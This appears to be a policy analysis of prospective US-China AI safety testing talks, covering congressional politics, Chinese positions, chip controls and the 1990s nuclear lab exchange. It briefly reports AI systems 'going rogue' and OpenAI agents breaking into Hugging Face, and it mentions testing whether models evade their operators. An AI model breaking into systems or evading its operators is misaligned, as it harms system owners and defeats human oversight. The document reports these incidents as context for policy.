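People who prioritize America's lead in AI see chips as the main issue. In April, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, told the China committee that the government should rigorously enforce the ban on selling advanced chips to China (Rosen, 2026, *Our AI Race with China*). Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that Anthropic argued for stricter export controls on the same day in May that Bessent announced plans for an AI protocol with Beijing. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers,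 so it would benefit from such controls. It also supports deeper engagement with China on safety, but Triolo complained that it hadn't explained how this could survive the diplomatic damage from stricter controls.

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, comes close to rejecting talks. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) accepted that AI safety standards might be discussed at the September summit. He advised officials to doubt that guardrails they couldn't enforce or verify would change Chinese behaviour, and to refuse any deal that sent China better chips. His objection to such guardrails is strong against a promise to limit dangerous models, but much weaker against a comparison of scores on a public model, because each side can check the result by rerunning the test.

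Supporters of narrow talks often begin with the risk of losing control of AI. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, called for a serious conversation about it in September, despite the lack of trust, because AI was advancing quickly and several systems had recently gone rogue. *Ahead of Beijing*, by retired FBI agent Steven Kelly and former Pentagon AI official Mark Beall, describes preparatory work on the subject in Shanghai and Beijing. Their backgrounds make them harder to dismiss as naive about China.

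Administration officials have publicly disagreed about how far engagement should go. Bessent wants to exchange testing practices, while the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has warned against a drift towards global governance. Trade policy adds another division. The administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China in January 2026 but kept controls on more advanced ones. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that in November, analysts cited new American chip curbs among the threats to the improvement in relations.

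Republicans in Congress have rarely challenged Trump on technology policy toward China. Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) found that the Republicans most hostile to China raised concerns about chip sales and TikTok but mostly stopped short of opposing the president. Their deference helps a channel that Trump supports but also makes it fragile, because they would have little reason to defend it if he lost interest or a Democrat succeeded him.

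### After the midterm elections

Democrats won the congressional elections of 3 November 2026. The majority party in each chamber chairs its committees, so Democrats who had been sending letters that agencies could ignore will gain the power to issue subpoenas. The House must also decide in January whether to renew the China committee, which expires at the end of each Congress.

Two days after the vote, Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat who works on technology policy, said that Chinese leaders don't "want rogue AI agents hacking their systems" any more than Americans do. He considered continued dialogue necessary (Robles and DiMolfetta, 2026, *Ongoing AI dialogue with China is necessary in coming Congress*). But Democrats also have reasons to look for faults in Trump's dealings with China, and those on the Foreign Relations Committee have already criticized chip sales.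 A Democratic majority may therefore support the talks while asking the people who run them far more questions.

A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could be a useful place to answer such questions. Seven of its 26 founding members are Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). Its three co-chairs are Nathaniel Moran of Texas, a Republican, and the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer, who both signed the September letter on talks with China. The caucus plans to have developers, independent experts and officials brief members on AI incidents, and CAISI could brief them in the same way.

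Public opinion gives lawmakers little guidance on China. The caucus cited polling in which more than half of voters considered AI a major issue and 43% trusted neither party to manage it. These figures come from a press release by politicians who want action on AI. They also concern AI in general, and a voter who fears AI might want Washington either to work with Beijing or to avoid working with it.

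### Does scrutiny prevent leaks or deter lawful contact?

There is fairly good evidence that scrutiny finds real problems, but most of it comes from outside AI safety. Moolenaar says that Pentagon-funded research on stealth technology at Duke University ended up in China and reportedly contributed to a Chinese fighter aircraft. If he is right, earlier questions might have prevented serious harm. But this is the chairman's own account, and stealth research is very different from testing whether a public model writes faulty code. It is harder to show that letters and hearings have stopped a leak, because nobody can observe the leaks that would otherwise have happened.

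There is little evidence yet that congressional attention could make a channel legitimate. The idea is plausible, because an official who has briefed both parties beforehand can remind them of the briefing when something goes wrong. Members of both parties asked for briefings in May, but CAISI has no public exchange with China on which to test the idea.

The evidence of deterrence is better, though also indirect. One source at NIST knew several foreign scientists who were leaving as soon as they could, even after the email that denied a ban. The chief executive of Icarus Quantum, which used NIST's facilities, said the company would leave Colorado because of the changes. These people were reacting to rules that NIST's own managers had made and then partly withdrawn, so Congress wasn't clearly responsible. The episode suggests that unclear rules can drive people away even without a formal ban,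 and a CAISI official considering a trip to Shanghai would face many unclear rules.

People outside government seem less easily deterred. Kelly and Beall published an account of their work in China under their own names, and Scott Singer convenes unofficial talks between American and Chinese AI experts, according to the Carnegie Endowment. They also risk less than a civil servant, since a senator can't block their promotion or cut their agency's budget.

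If CAISI's staff avoid China, Congress might not be the reason. Harding notes that China detained an American researcher, Min Zin, who had travelled to an academic conference at the Chinese government's invitation. The State Department declared the detention wrongful in August 2026. The White House also forced out CAISI's director, Collin Burns, after four days. Either event could persuade a careful official to decline an invitation that the law allows.

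## What does Beijing want, and what holds it back?

Beijing wants to take part in AI talks with Washington as an equal, and it wants global rules to be made mainly at the United Nations. A small exchange between testers could fit both aims. But Chinese officials link AI safety to chip controls, American blacklists and Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos. The people who negotiate for China also don't control the institutions that test models.

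### Equality, human control and the United Nations

One of the four parts of Xi Jinping's speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 was about safety. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) quotes his appeal to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi also called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response, all of which need people who can test models.

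China expresses its demand for equality in the phrase "respect, fairness and reciprocity". Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reports that the two presidents agreed in September to base the relationship on those principles. Three days after the visit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun applied the same words to the AI dialogue. China's public texts don't specify whether reciprocity between testers would mean that each side explains its methods or that each examines the other's models.

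At Guo's press conference, a reporter suggested that a two-country dialogue was closer to the American model of AI governance and asked whether China's position had shifted. Guo restated China's usual position on the United Nations, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

China has also built its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Quartz (2026), it has its headquarters in Shanghai, and 29 countries signed up at the July conference. Asia Times counted 28 partner countries, mostly from the developing world. Xi promised training programmes for developing countries. Quartz describes WAICO as a rival to Pax Silica, a 35-member, American-led initiative on AI supply chains.

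*Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, assigns crisis communication, misuse of models and emergency response to bilateral channels, and governance that includes everyone to multilateral ones. On this view, CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory could compare test results without reducing the role of the United Nations or WAICO.

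The two aims would conflict if the comparison became a standard. Other countries might adopt a test that the United States and China had written together, and developing countries would be following rules they had no part in making. The two sides could reduce this problem by publishing their methods and inviting comments from other countries.

China has reason to be suspicious on this point. In May, Bessent spoke of putting American best practices and values into AI models and then rolling "those out to the world", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Beijing may see his later offer to exchange best practices as part of the same plan.

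### What Chinese specialists propose

Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's CISS, wants a narrow channel. In May 2026 she called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic", according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She suggested exchanges on evaluation, terms and incidents, and exercises in which both sides work through the same scenario, together or separately.

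By September Xiao's proposals had become more practical. A joint technical working group would meet regularly to discuss evaluation methods, testing before release and the classification of risks. To handle incidents, the two governments would first name emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She also wants experts to be able to meet online or in third countries, because researchers worry that joining a technical discussion could make it harder for them to travel later.

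Xiao wrote that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and that Beijing hadn't published a clear agenda, which left the United States to suggest most of the topics. 玉渊谭天 later filled part of that gap by publishing the list of topics for November.

Her CISS colleague Sun Chenghao builds on the 2024 promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun proposes asking Britain, France and Russia to adopt it too. Sun also proposes that China and the United States break nuclear scenarios down into individual decisions and look for the risks that AI adds to each. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the two countries would have to agree on which uses are unacceptable.

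That plan gives CAISI little to do, and Sun warns against rushing into technical cooperation on military matters. The civilian proposals suit testers better. Sun wants the two countries to develop ways of grading and assessing risks, such as loss of control over AI and AI help with biological weapons, that other countries could accept.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University is the most insistent on reciprocity. She supports mutual exchanges on incidents, evaluation methods and red-teaming, but says China won't accept assessment frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". If CAISI sent its scoring rules for biological uplift to the Shanghai AI Laboratory and asked only for the scores, Cai would probably object. She might accept the same test if specialists from both countries had written the rules. CAISI would then have to explain to its superiors why it was giving China a say in them when its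 mission is to secure American dominance of AI standards.

These three work at universities that take part in international exchanges, so they may be more favourable to talks than officials are. Some Chinese commentators expect much less. Asia Times reported in July that Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, predicted "toothless risk management clauses" and no American concessions on technology.

### Chip controls as a bargaining issue

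China complained about chip controls at the first AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued another rule, this one on remote access, in which a company uses chips in another country over the internet. Chinese developers had been training models this way in South-East Asian data centres.

According to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), the rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The law firm Morrison Foerster says it covers chips for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Guo called the rule economic coercion and said it went against what the two sides had agreed. The United States says that chips were at high risk of reaching China illegally through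 those countries, and that the rule keeps sensitive technology from countries under restrictions.

Even American concessions have caused complaints. By May, the Commerce Department had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would pass through the United States for testing. The Fudan researchers describe Chinese fears that someone could tamper with the chips on the way, and they doubt that Beijing will accept such "conditional approval" in place of normal market access. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended withholding the best chips, saying it would be "dumb" to sell them to a country that could copy and overtake them.

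The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test" of each side's sincerity in the AI talks. They have a point, because chip licences and deliveries are easier to check than a promise to take safety seriously. But Washington wouldn't relax its chip controls just to compare test scores with Chinese testers, because CAISI can already download and test China's open-weight models. Beijing would have more leverage if Washington needed something it couldn't get alone, such as help in stopping a Chinese company from releasing a dangerous model.

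Xiao advised both governments in September to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Washington did the opposite in November, but Xi still met Trump and appealed for coordination on AI risks. This suggests chip controls don't automatically stop the talks. However, Beijing could cancel a workshop for testers much more easily than a meeting of presidents, so lower-level contacts may be more fragile.

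### Blacklists

The United States listed the Beijing academy BAAI over alleged military work, which the academy denies. Because BAAI belongs to CnAISDA, the listing affects testers more directly than chip controls do. When the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies it links to the Chinese military, Beijing responded in June 2026 by putting export controls on two American rare-earth companies. By August, Chinese officials were drafting options to sanction or list American AI companies if Washington acted first, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Listing Anthropic would do the company little harm, since it doesn't operate in China, but could make Chinese testers nervous about any contact with its staff.

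### The request for Mythos

Anthropic's decision to keep Claude Mythos from China became a diplomatic issue after a closed meeting in Singapore, which the Carnegie Endowment hosted as part of a Track 2 dialogue. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks* relays a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to the model, and they refused. The request alarmed the White House's National Security Council, and American officials said Beijing had almost certainly approved it.

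Either the Chinese government used an unofficial meeting to make an official request, or Washington mistook one person's initiative for state policy. Either possibility is a reason for a technical channel to make clear whom each participant represents.

Chinese officials fear that the United States could use Mythos as a weapon, and they ask why China can't use it for ordinary purposes, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). A Chinese electricity company, for example, could use Mythos to find weaknesses in its own systems before an attacker did. The officials had some reason for concern, because media reports said the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of Chinese power facilities. The foreign ministry protested over those reports in March, according to China Daily (2026).

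Anthropic replies that it blocks Chinese-controlled companies for reasons of American national security. It has also accused Alibaba of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to access Claude. On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry rejected the charge the next day in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called distillation a normal technical and commercial matter and accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly".

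China has a real defensive need, but the American objection is also sound, because a model that finds flaws in a Chinese power grid can find them in an American one. Anthropic could meet part of the need without giving anyone in China the model, by privately telling the makers of Chinese products about the flaws Mythos finds.

The dispute also affects how each side understands testing. Asia Society reports that Chinese researchers believe they need access to a system to judge its safety, while people in Washington easily take this as a demand for American technology. This is another reason to begin with open-weight models.

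### Who in Beijing would have to agree?

No Chinese agency both understands the most advanced models and has authority over all the ministries involved. The table shows the main division of powers, as Asia Society describes it, and the likely effect on a technical channel.

| Body | Main powers over AI | Likely effect on a channel |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberspace Administration | Registers AI services and requires security assessments | Could restrict what TC260 or a company shares |
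| Industry ministry | Industrial policy and technical standards | Could let CAICT take part, or stop it |
| State planning agency (NDRC) | Investment, computing centres and economic plans | Could object if safety work seemed to slow the industry |
| Public security and state security ministries | Cybercrime, infrastructure protection and intelligence | Could object on grounds of secrecy |
| Foreign ministry | International talks | Can agree on principles but can't order a test |
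| Commerce Ministry | Export controls and trade talks | Can put testing on the agenda but needs others to carry it out |

The armed forces follow AI through a separate system. Asia Society therefore concludes that the formal negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. Vice-Premier He Lifeng can agree with Bessent that testers should meet, but the industry ministry would still have to let CAICT's staff attend, and the security ministries might oppose the meeting.

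The foreign ministry has a coordinator for AI affairs, Sun Xiaobo, but the ministry lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the other agencies. It relies heavily on outside experts, including Xue Lan and Fu Ying at Tsinghua. These experts have no authority to approve a proposal from CAISI, but they could explain it to diplomats and then help design the exchange.

Asia Society regards access to Xi as decisive. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace, so warnings about AI from the Cyberspace Administration can reach Xi quickly. Security officials may be becoming more interested in AI risks. Castillo and Chan (2026) report in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* that the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. That could help a proposal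 for incident warnings, but intelligence officials might want to keep the details secret.

These divisions have already slowed preparations. In July, Beijing planned to spend about a month deciding which ministries to send to the September talks, according to Quartz, which cited Reuters. Washington has a similar problem, so a proposal for testers to meet could wait for approval in both capitals.

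### The interest in open-weight models

Xi presents China as the leading supporter of open AI. Chinese companies gain foreign users by publishing their models, and those users may then also adopt Chinese software and cloud services. The June 2026 ban on foreigners' use of Anthropic's best models probably helped the Chinese companies, since nobody can switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

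This makes attacks by criminals or terrorists using open-weight models, one of Washington's main concerns, an awkward subject for Beijing. The two governments considered such attacks, among other topics, before the May summit. Cai wants talks about misuse but warns against using safety as an excuse to restrict open models. As an example of their benefits, Xiao notes that an open Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

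Beijing may not keep its best models open, however. In July, officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and others whether to limit foreign access to the most advanced Chinese systems, according to *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (2026). If Beijing limited access, CAISI could no longer download those models to test them. A channel would then be worth more to the Americans, and Beijing would have more leverage over its terms.

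### How much do public statements reveal?

Beijing's public statements are a poor guide to the conditions it will insist on. On 30 August, 玉渊谭天, the account linked to state television, demanded that Washington prove American AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" talks. Three weeks later, He Lifeng met Bessent in New York, although the United States had introduced no such rules. The demand may have been a bargaining position, or Beijing may not have regarded the New York exchange as substantive.

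The same August post accused Washington of turning its own safety boundaries into "the default rules for the entire world". Cai objects to American assessment rules on similar grounds, as the Fudan researchers do to American conditions on chips. Together, these objections are stronger evidence of what China will refuse than any one of them alone, so any proposal that asks Chinese institutions to apply a finished CAISI test is likely to fail.

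There is less evidence of what the leadership would accept. Foreign Minister Wang Yi said after the September summit that the presidents had agreed to use the AI dialogue well and jointly prevent misuse, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Neither Wang's remarks nor the official Chinese list of results confirms Bessent's expectation that the two sides will share testing methods. Xiao's working group would share these methods, but her support doesn't commit the government.

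Asia Society suggests watching whether China's delegation includes Zeng Yi, who directs Beijing's municipal AI safety institute. His presence, or that of a tester from CAICT or the Shanghai AI Laboratory, would be better evidence that Beijing wants technical work than another promise to cooperate would be.

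## Why did earlier technical links end?

The closest precedent for a link between American and Chinese AI testers is an exchange between the two countries' nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s. It ended in 1999, after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China of stealing warhead designs and Beijing cancelled its scientists' meetings with the Americans. No public evidence shows that secrets leaked through the exchange. Civilian nuclear cooperation recovered within a few years and led to a training centre in Beijing. A dialogue on cybercrime agreed in 2015 lasted about two years.

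### The nuclear weapons laboratories

*A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) traces the exchange to more than a decade of visits between weapons scientists. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory from 1986 to 1997, helped set up the exchange. In July 1994 the State Department asked the Energy Department to begin formal contacts on arms control and stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. China was then negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and American officials suspected it of helping Pakistan's nuclear programme.

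Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia took part in the programme for the United States. Their main partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The China Institute of Atomic Energy, a civilian body, joined later. Each country paid its own costs. *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique by Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999), says that the programme at its peak employed the equivalent of two full-time scientists at each American laboratory.

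The largest project was a demonstration near Beijing in July 1998 of how to protect and account for nuclear material. *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program* (Prindle, 1998) describes a vault-type room containing real nuclear material. The Chinese provided the instruments for measuring it, and the Americans provided sensors, alarms and accounting software.

The accounting works like a bank statement. If a storage site begins the month with 100 kg of uranium, receives 20 kg and sends out 15 kg, it should then hold 105 kg. If inspectors measure only 104.7 kg, they have to explain a gap of 0.3 kg. If their measurements are usually accurate to within 0.1 kg, the gap is probably real, and they should look for a mistake in the records or theft.

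The laboratories also compiled a glossary and compared methods of using weather data to find the source of a radioactive release. To compare the methods, both sides applied their models to the same sample problems, much as AI testers would in parallel testing. In August 1997, at a meeting that eighteen people travelled 28 hours to attend, the Americans explained to Chinese weapons scientists how American scientists help to control nuclear exports.

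#### What each side kept back

The American government allowed no discussion of weapon design. A group of officials from the State, Energy and Defense Departments, the White House and the arms control agency approved every topic. Counterintelligence staff checked the Chinese visitors' backgrounds and questioned American travellers when they returned. The Americans travelled as a group, brought their own interpreters and spoke English even if they knew Chinese.

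The limits excluded some subjects that might have made weapons safer. In the early 1980s, Chinese specialists asked for help with permissive action links, the locks against unauthorised use that Washington had described to the Soviet Union. The Energy Department refused, arguing that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbade such help.

China also limited cooperation. In 1996 the Americans proposed that both countries study the seismic signals from mining explosions, which can resemble small nuclear tests. The institute that had run China's nuclear tests declined because it feared the data might reveal how powerful its past tests were. In October 1994 the academy tested a nuclear weapon while its director was hosting Hecker's delegation at its headquarters, and Hecker didn't know about the test at the time. Friendly relations between scientists evidently gave the Americans only a partial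 view of what China was doing.

### The Cox Report

In June 1998, the House set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its missiles. The committee turned to nuclear weapons in October and heard testimony on them on only two days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*. The committee's five Republicans and four Democrats approved its report unanimously on 30 December.

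The committee concluded that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads. One important piece of evidence was a Chinese document that an informant had brought to the CIA in 1995. It contained details of the W-88, an advanced warhead carried on submarines. Lewis Franklin, one of the Stanford critics, pointed out that only 35 of the published report's roughly 900 pages dealt with nuclear weapons.

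*The Cox Report and the US* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's argument that visits and conferences under the laboratory exchange let Chinese scientists meet Americans outside official sessions, which made the Americans easier to target. This was a narrower charge than theft, since the passage identifies no secret that anyone passed through the exchange. The committee also complained that the government had never definitively compared the risks of such visits with their benefits. That criticism was fair, but the Cox Report did not attempt the comparison either, as Panofsky objected in *Assessing the Cost vs. Benefit Of U.S.-Chinese Scientific Cooperation*.

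#### How the exchange stopped

Beijing began to withdraw in February 1999, three months before the public version of the report came out. The former testing institute said work on verifying the test ban would have to wait for a better time. Sha Zukang, the foreign ministry's head of arms control, pulled out of a meeting at Sandia because a Chinese official's presence there would inflame passions.

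On 6 March *The New York Times* reported that China had stolen nuclear secrets from Los Alamos. The laboratory dismissed one of its scientists, Wen Ho Lee, two days later. Prosecutors never charged Lee with espionage, but they persuaded a judge to hold him in solitary confinement. He eventually pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information, and the judge apologised to him. American agencies and Congress strongly discouraged further contact with China, and Beijing ended its exchanges with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

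#### Was the report right?

Johnston and colleagues found that the committee had overstated its case and hadn't distinguished stolen information from what China had learned on its own or from public sources. Some of the critics had a stake in the matter. Di Capua worked on Chinese affairs at Livermore, and Panofsky had close ties with Chinese physicists. But according to the Arms Control Association, two Democrats on the committee, Norman Dicks and John Spratt, also criticised its reliance on worst-case conclusions.

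A separate review for the director of central intelligence, led by Admiral David Jeremiah, is the best check on both sides' claims. As Hecker summarises it, the panel found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, which had probably helped its programme. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also asked for a separate assessment of scientific contacts and noted their potential value for safety and arms control. The espionage was therefore real, but the panel's findings didn't show that the exchange was to blame.

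### Two conditions for starting again

By 2004 relations had improved, and both countries' weapons scientists wanted to resume cooperation. General Qian Shaojun, who ran China's nuclear weapons research, first wanted a letter from the Energy Department stating that their earlier work together had been legal and had benefited both countries.

Linton Brooks, the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, could get officials in Washington to agree that the exchange had been legal, but not to write that it had been beneficial, because many still accepted the suspicions in the Cox Report. Brooks told Hecker that the Chinese should look to the future. But the report had hurt Chinese scientists too. Hu Side, a former director of the weapons academy, explained that many people in China now believed the country's nuclear pioneers had merely copied the Americans.

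Neither the Bush nor the Obama administration sent the letter. *U.S.-China Nuclear Security Exchanges Hampered by Lingering Suspicions* (Nextgov, 2014) reported that resuming the exchange was still a sensitive subject. Meanwhile, China kept working with Russian weapons laboratories, so the break ended American access without isolating the Chinese scientists.

### What did each side gain?

Before the formal exchange began, American visitors learned a great deal about China's secretive weapons programme. According to AFSA, the association of American diplomats, what they saw of the geology and depth of the test tunnels later helped the United States to estimate the power of Chinese weapons more precisely. China gained methods for guarding its material. In Hecker's view, it gained something more lasting by learning how American laboratories trained people and organised research, which interested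 its scientists more than particular secrets did. The weapons academy later rebuilt itself along similar lines. This is a serious concern for supporters of an AI channel, because a rule against sharing classified information wouldn't have stopped China from learning how the laboratories worked.

The evidence that the exchange changed Chinese behaviour is weaker. China issued new rules on nuclear exports in the same week as the 1997 workshop, too soon for the workshop to have caused them. Hecker believes decades of cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites, but he also writes that the Americans aren't sure how much the military sites adopted. His evidence is much better for the civilian sites, which he saw change over some 40 visits.

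### The nuclear security centre in Beijing

Civilian cooperation had a firmer legal basis in a 1997 agreement on the peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Before the 2008 Beijing Olympics, American and Chinese specialists put new barriers around radioactive material near the venues. This is the clearest change in behaviour in any of these cases.

In January 2011 the two governments agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security in Beijing. Pregenzer's *Technical Cooperation in U.S* (2011) reports that the centre's designers based its testing facilities largely on those at Sandia Labs. Four American laboratories and a Pentagon agency contributed equipment and expertise, according to Sandia. The centre opened on 18 March 2016 and could train about 2,000 people a year from China and other countries in the region, according to Xinhua's *China-US nuclear security center goes online*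 (2016).

The number of training places doesn't show how much safer nuclear sites became. The centre also left out the sites with the most dangerous material. The Belfer Center's *Towards Deeper U.S.-China Nuclear Security Cooperation* noted that the two countries were cooperating in every area except the military. Hecker names no scandal that ended the joint work, but by July 2026 he considered military and technical nuclear cooperation "essentially nonexistent".

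### The 2015 agreement on commercial hacking

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. They also created a dialogue in which ministers would review how each country answered the other's requests for help with cybercrime, and agreed on a hotline for urgent cases. The dialogue met three times before Obama left office. The Trump administration replaced it with a broader dialogue on law enforcement and cybersecurity, which met in October 2017 and then lapsed.

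Hacking did fall for a while. The American security firm FireEye reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups based in China had dropped sharply. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement may have prolonged it but can't have started it. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of breaking its promise.

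### The three cases compared

| | Weapons laboratories | Beijing centre | Cybercrime dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Letters between departments and laboratory directors, with no agreement between governments | The 1997 agreement and a 2011 memorandum | A political promise by two presidents |
| Sensitivity | Unclassified methods, but weapons designers on both sides | Civilian security methods and equipment | Evidence about crimes and attacks |
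| Political protection at home | A few senior American officials | Support from both presidents and the nuclear security summits | Support from both presidents |
| What ended it | The Cox Report and Chinese cancellations | A gradual decline in cooperation | A change of president, then new accusations |

The civilian nuclear work recovered after 1999, but the weapons exchange didn't. The 1997 agreement may explain the difference, since it gave officials an existing arrangement to return to. But the civilian work was also less sensitive, and two cases aren't enough to tell which advantage mattered more.

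The weapons exchange ended despite strict security. Its organisers had foreseen that a mishap, "real or perceived", could end it, and they guarded carefully against espionage but did less to prepare for a political attack. Prindle wrote in 1998 that the programme needed better ways to explain to people in the United States what it had learned. Charles Curtis, its strongest supporter in the Energy Department, had left the year before. The problem persists, since Hecker thinks a recent House report on the department's research ties with China echoes the Cox Report.

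### Where AI differs

The American weapons laboratories belonged to the government, so officials could decide what visitors saw. Much of the important knowledge about AI belongs to private companies, and a spying case at one of them could discredit the channel even if CAISI had done nothing wrong.

AI also changes much faster. The laboratories took four years to go from the State Department's request to their main demonstration. In 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.3 about two months after GLM-5.2. A joint AI test that needed four years of approvals would cover models that hardly anyone still used. One advantage of this speed is that a leaked test score soon goes out of date. Skill at drawing out a model's abilities stays useful for longer, and Hecker thinks that kind of know-how is what China valued most in the 1990s.

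The greatest difference from nuclear work is that an AI model can be copied. Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen uranium is missing from the stock, but someone who steals a model's weights leaves the original file intact, so counting files would reveal nothing. The harmless and dangerous parts of AI work are also harder to separate. Knowing how to guard uranium doesn't help anyone design a warhead, but knowing how to test a model can help a developer improve one. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) therefore considers non-technical subjects, such as risk frameworks and red lines, less likely to help Chinese AI development. Keeping to those subjects would reduce that risk but exclude parallel testing, the nearest AI equivalent to what the laboratories did together in 1998.

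## Is a technical channel worth having, and in what form?

The case for a technical channel depends on four claims: that some AI accidents or misuse would harm both countries, that each country knows things that would reduce the other's risk, that each can share this knowledge without helping its rival more than itself, and that the channel would work when needed.

There is good evidence that both countries face the same dangers from AI. It is harder to find knowledge that is both useful to a rival and safe to share, because unpublished material is often the most sensitive. Nobody knows yet whether an American-Chinese AI channel would work in an emergency.

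### Would the same accident hurt both countries?

Before the Beijing summit in May 2026, a Carnegie Endowment commentary argued that people could misuse a dangerous model anywhere, whether it was built in San Francisco or Shenzhen. Other governments evidently agreed. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, Singapore's Cyber Security Agency asked the boards of all critical infrastructure operators to reassess their defences, according to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that the Chinese party newspaper People's Daily had listed AI safety alongside climate change as a challenge for both China and the United States.

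Even Chris McGuire, a leading sceptic of the talks, accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a non-state actor using AI to make a biological weapon could be catastrophic for both countries. McGuire led policy on AI and China at the White House under Joe Biden and now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

McGuire objects that the Chinese government worries more about falling behind in AI than about terrorists using it, and there is some support for this. One speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* had heard mixed accounts from people who deal with the Chinese bureaucracy, including that some officials saw Mythos as just another cyber problem they had under control. According to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, someone familiar with the official talks told Nikkei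 that China's leaders seemed too confident that their internet firewall would protect them. The firewall was built to stop people from reading foreign websites and is poor protection against AI agents that look for flaws in software.

If Chinese leaders do underestimate the danger, they have less reason to cooperate, but Americans have more reason to explain it to them. Some people in China would probably listen. Kelly and Beall visited in the spring and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue on loss of control.

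Not every AI risk belongs in such a dialogue. Tsinghua CISS suggests using the three categories in the International AI Safety Report: misuse by non-state actors, malfunction of advanced systems, and systemic risks (wider effects on society). Testers can measure whether a model helps with a weapon or evades its operators. They can contribute much less on a problem like unemployment, which each government will have to handle mostly at home.

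### Doesn't published research already suffice?

Much evidence supports this objection. The Shanghai AI Laboratory uses British testing software without any agreement between governments, and CAISI tests Chinese open-weight models by downloading them. The benefits of a channel therefore include only what it adds to this existing work.

A technical channel could provide information that companies don't publish. In May 2026 Anthropic counted only three of 13 top Chinese laboratories as having published safety evaluations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. A column republished in September by Jewish World Review put the figure at five of ten leading developers. Anthropic competes with the companies it counted, and the two counts cover different groups, so they don't show an improvement. In both, at least half of the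 leading Chinese developers had published no safety evaluations. To get unpublished results, CAISI would need help from a body with influence over the companies, such as CAICT, because a professor at Tsinghua may not know what they found either.

Another gap is practical knowledge about testing. In the same May commentary, the Carnegie Endowment compared AI evaluations to crash tests for cars, but noted that they are new and mostly not standardised. A car stays much the same after its crash test, but developers update their models and users discover new abilities in them, so a published score can quickly go out of date. Testers who talk regularly can tell each other when a result no longer holds, or how best to organise a red team.

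#### Does China give less than it gets?

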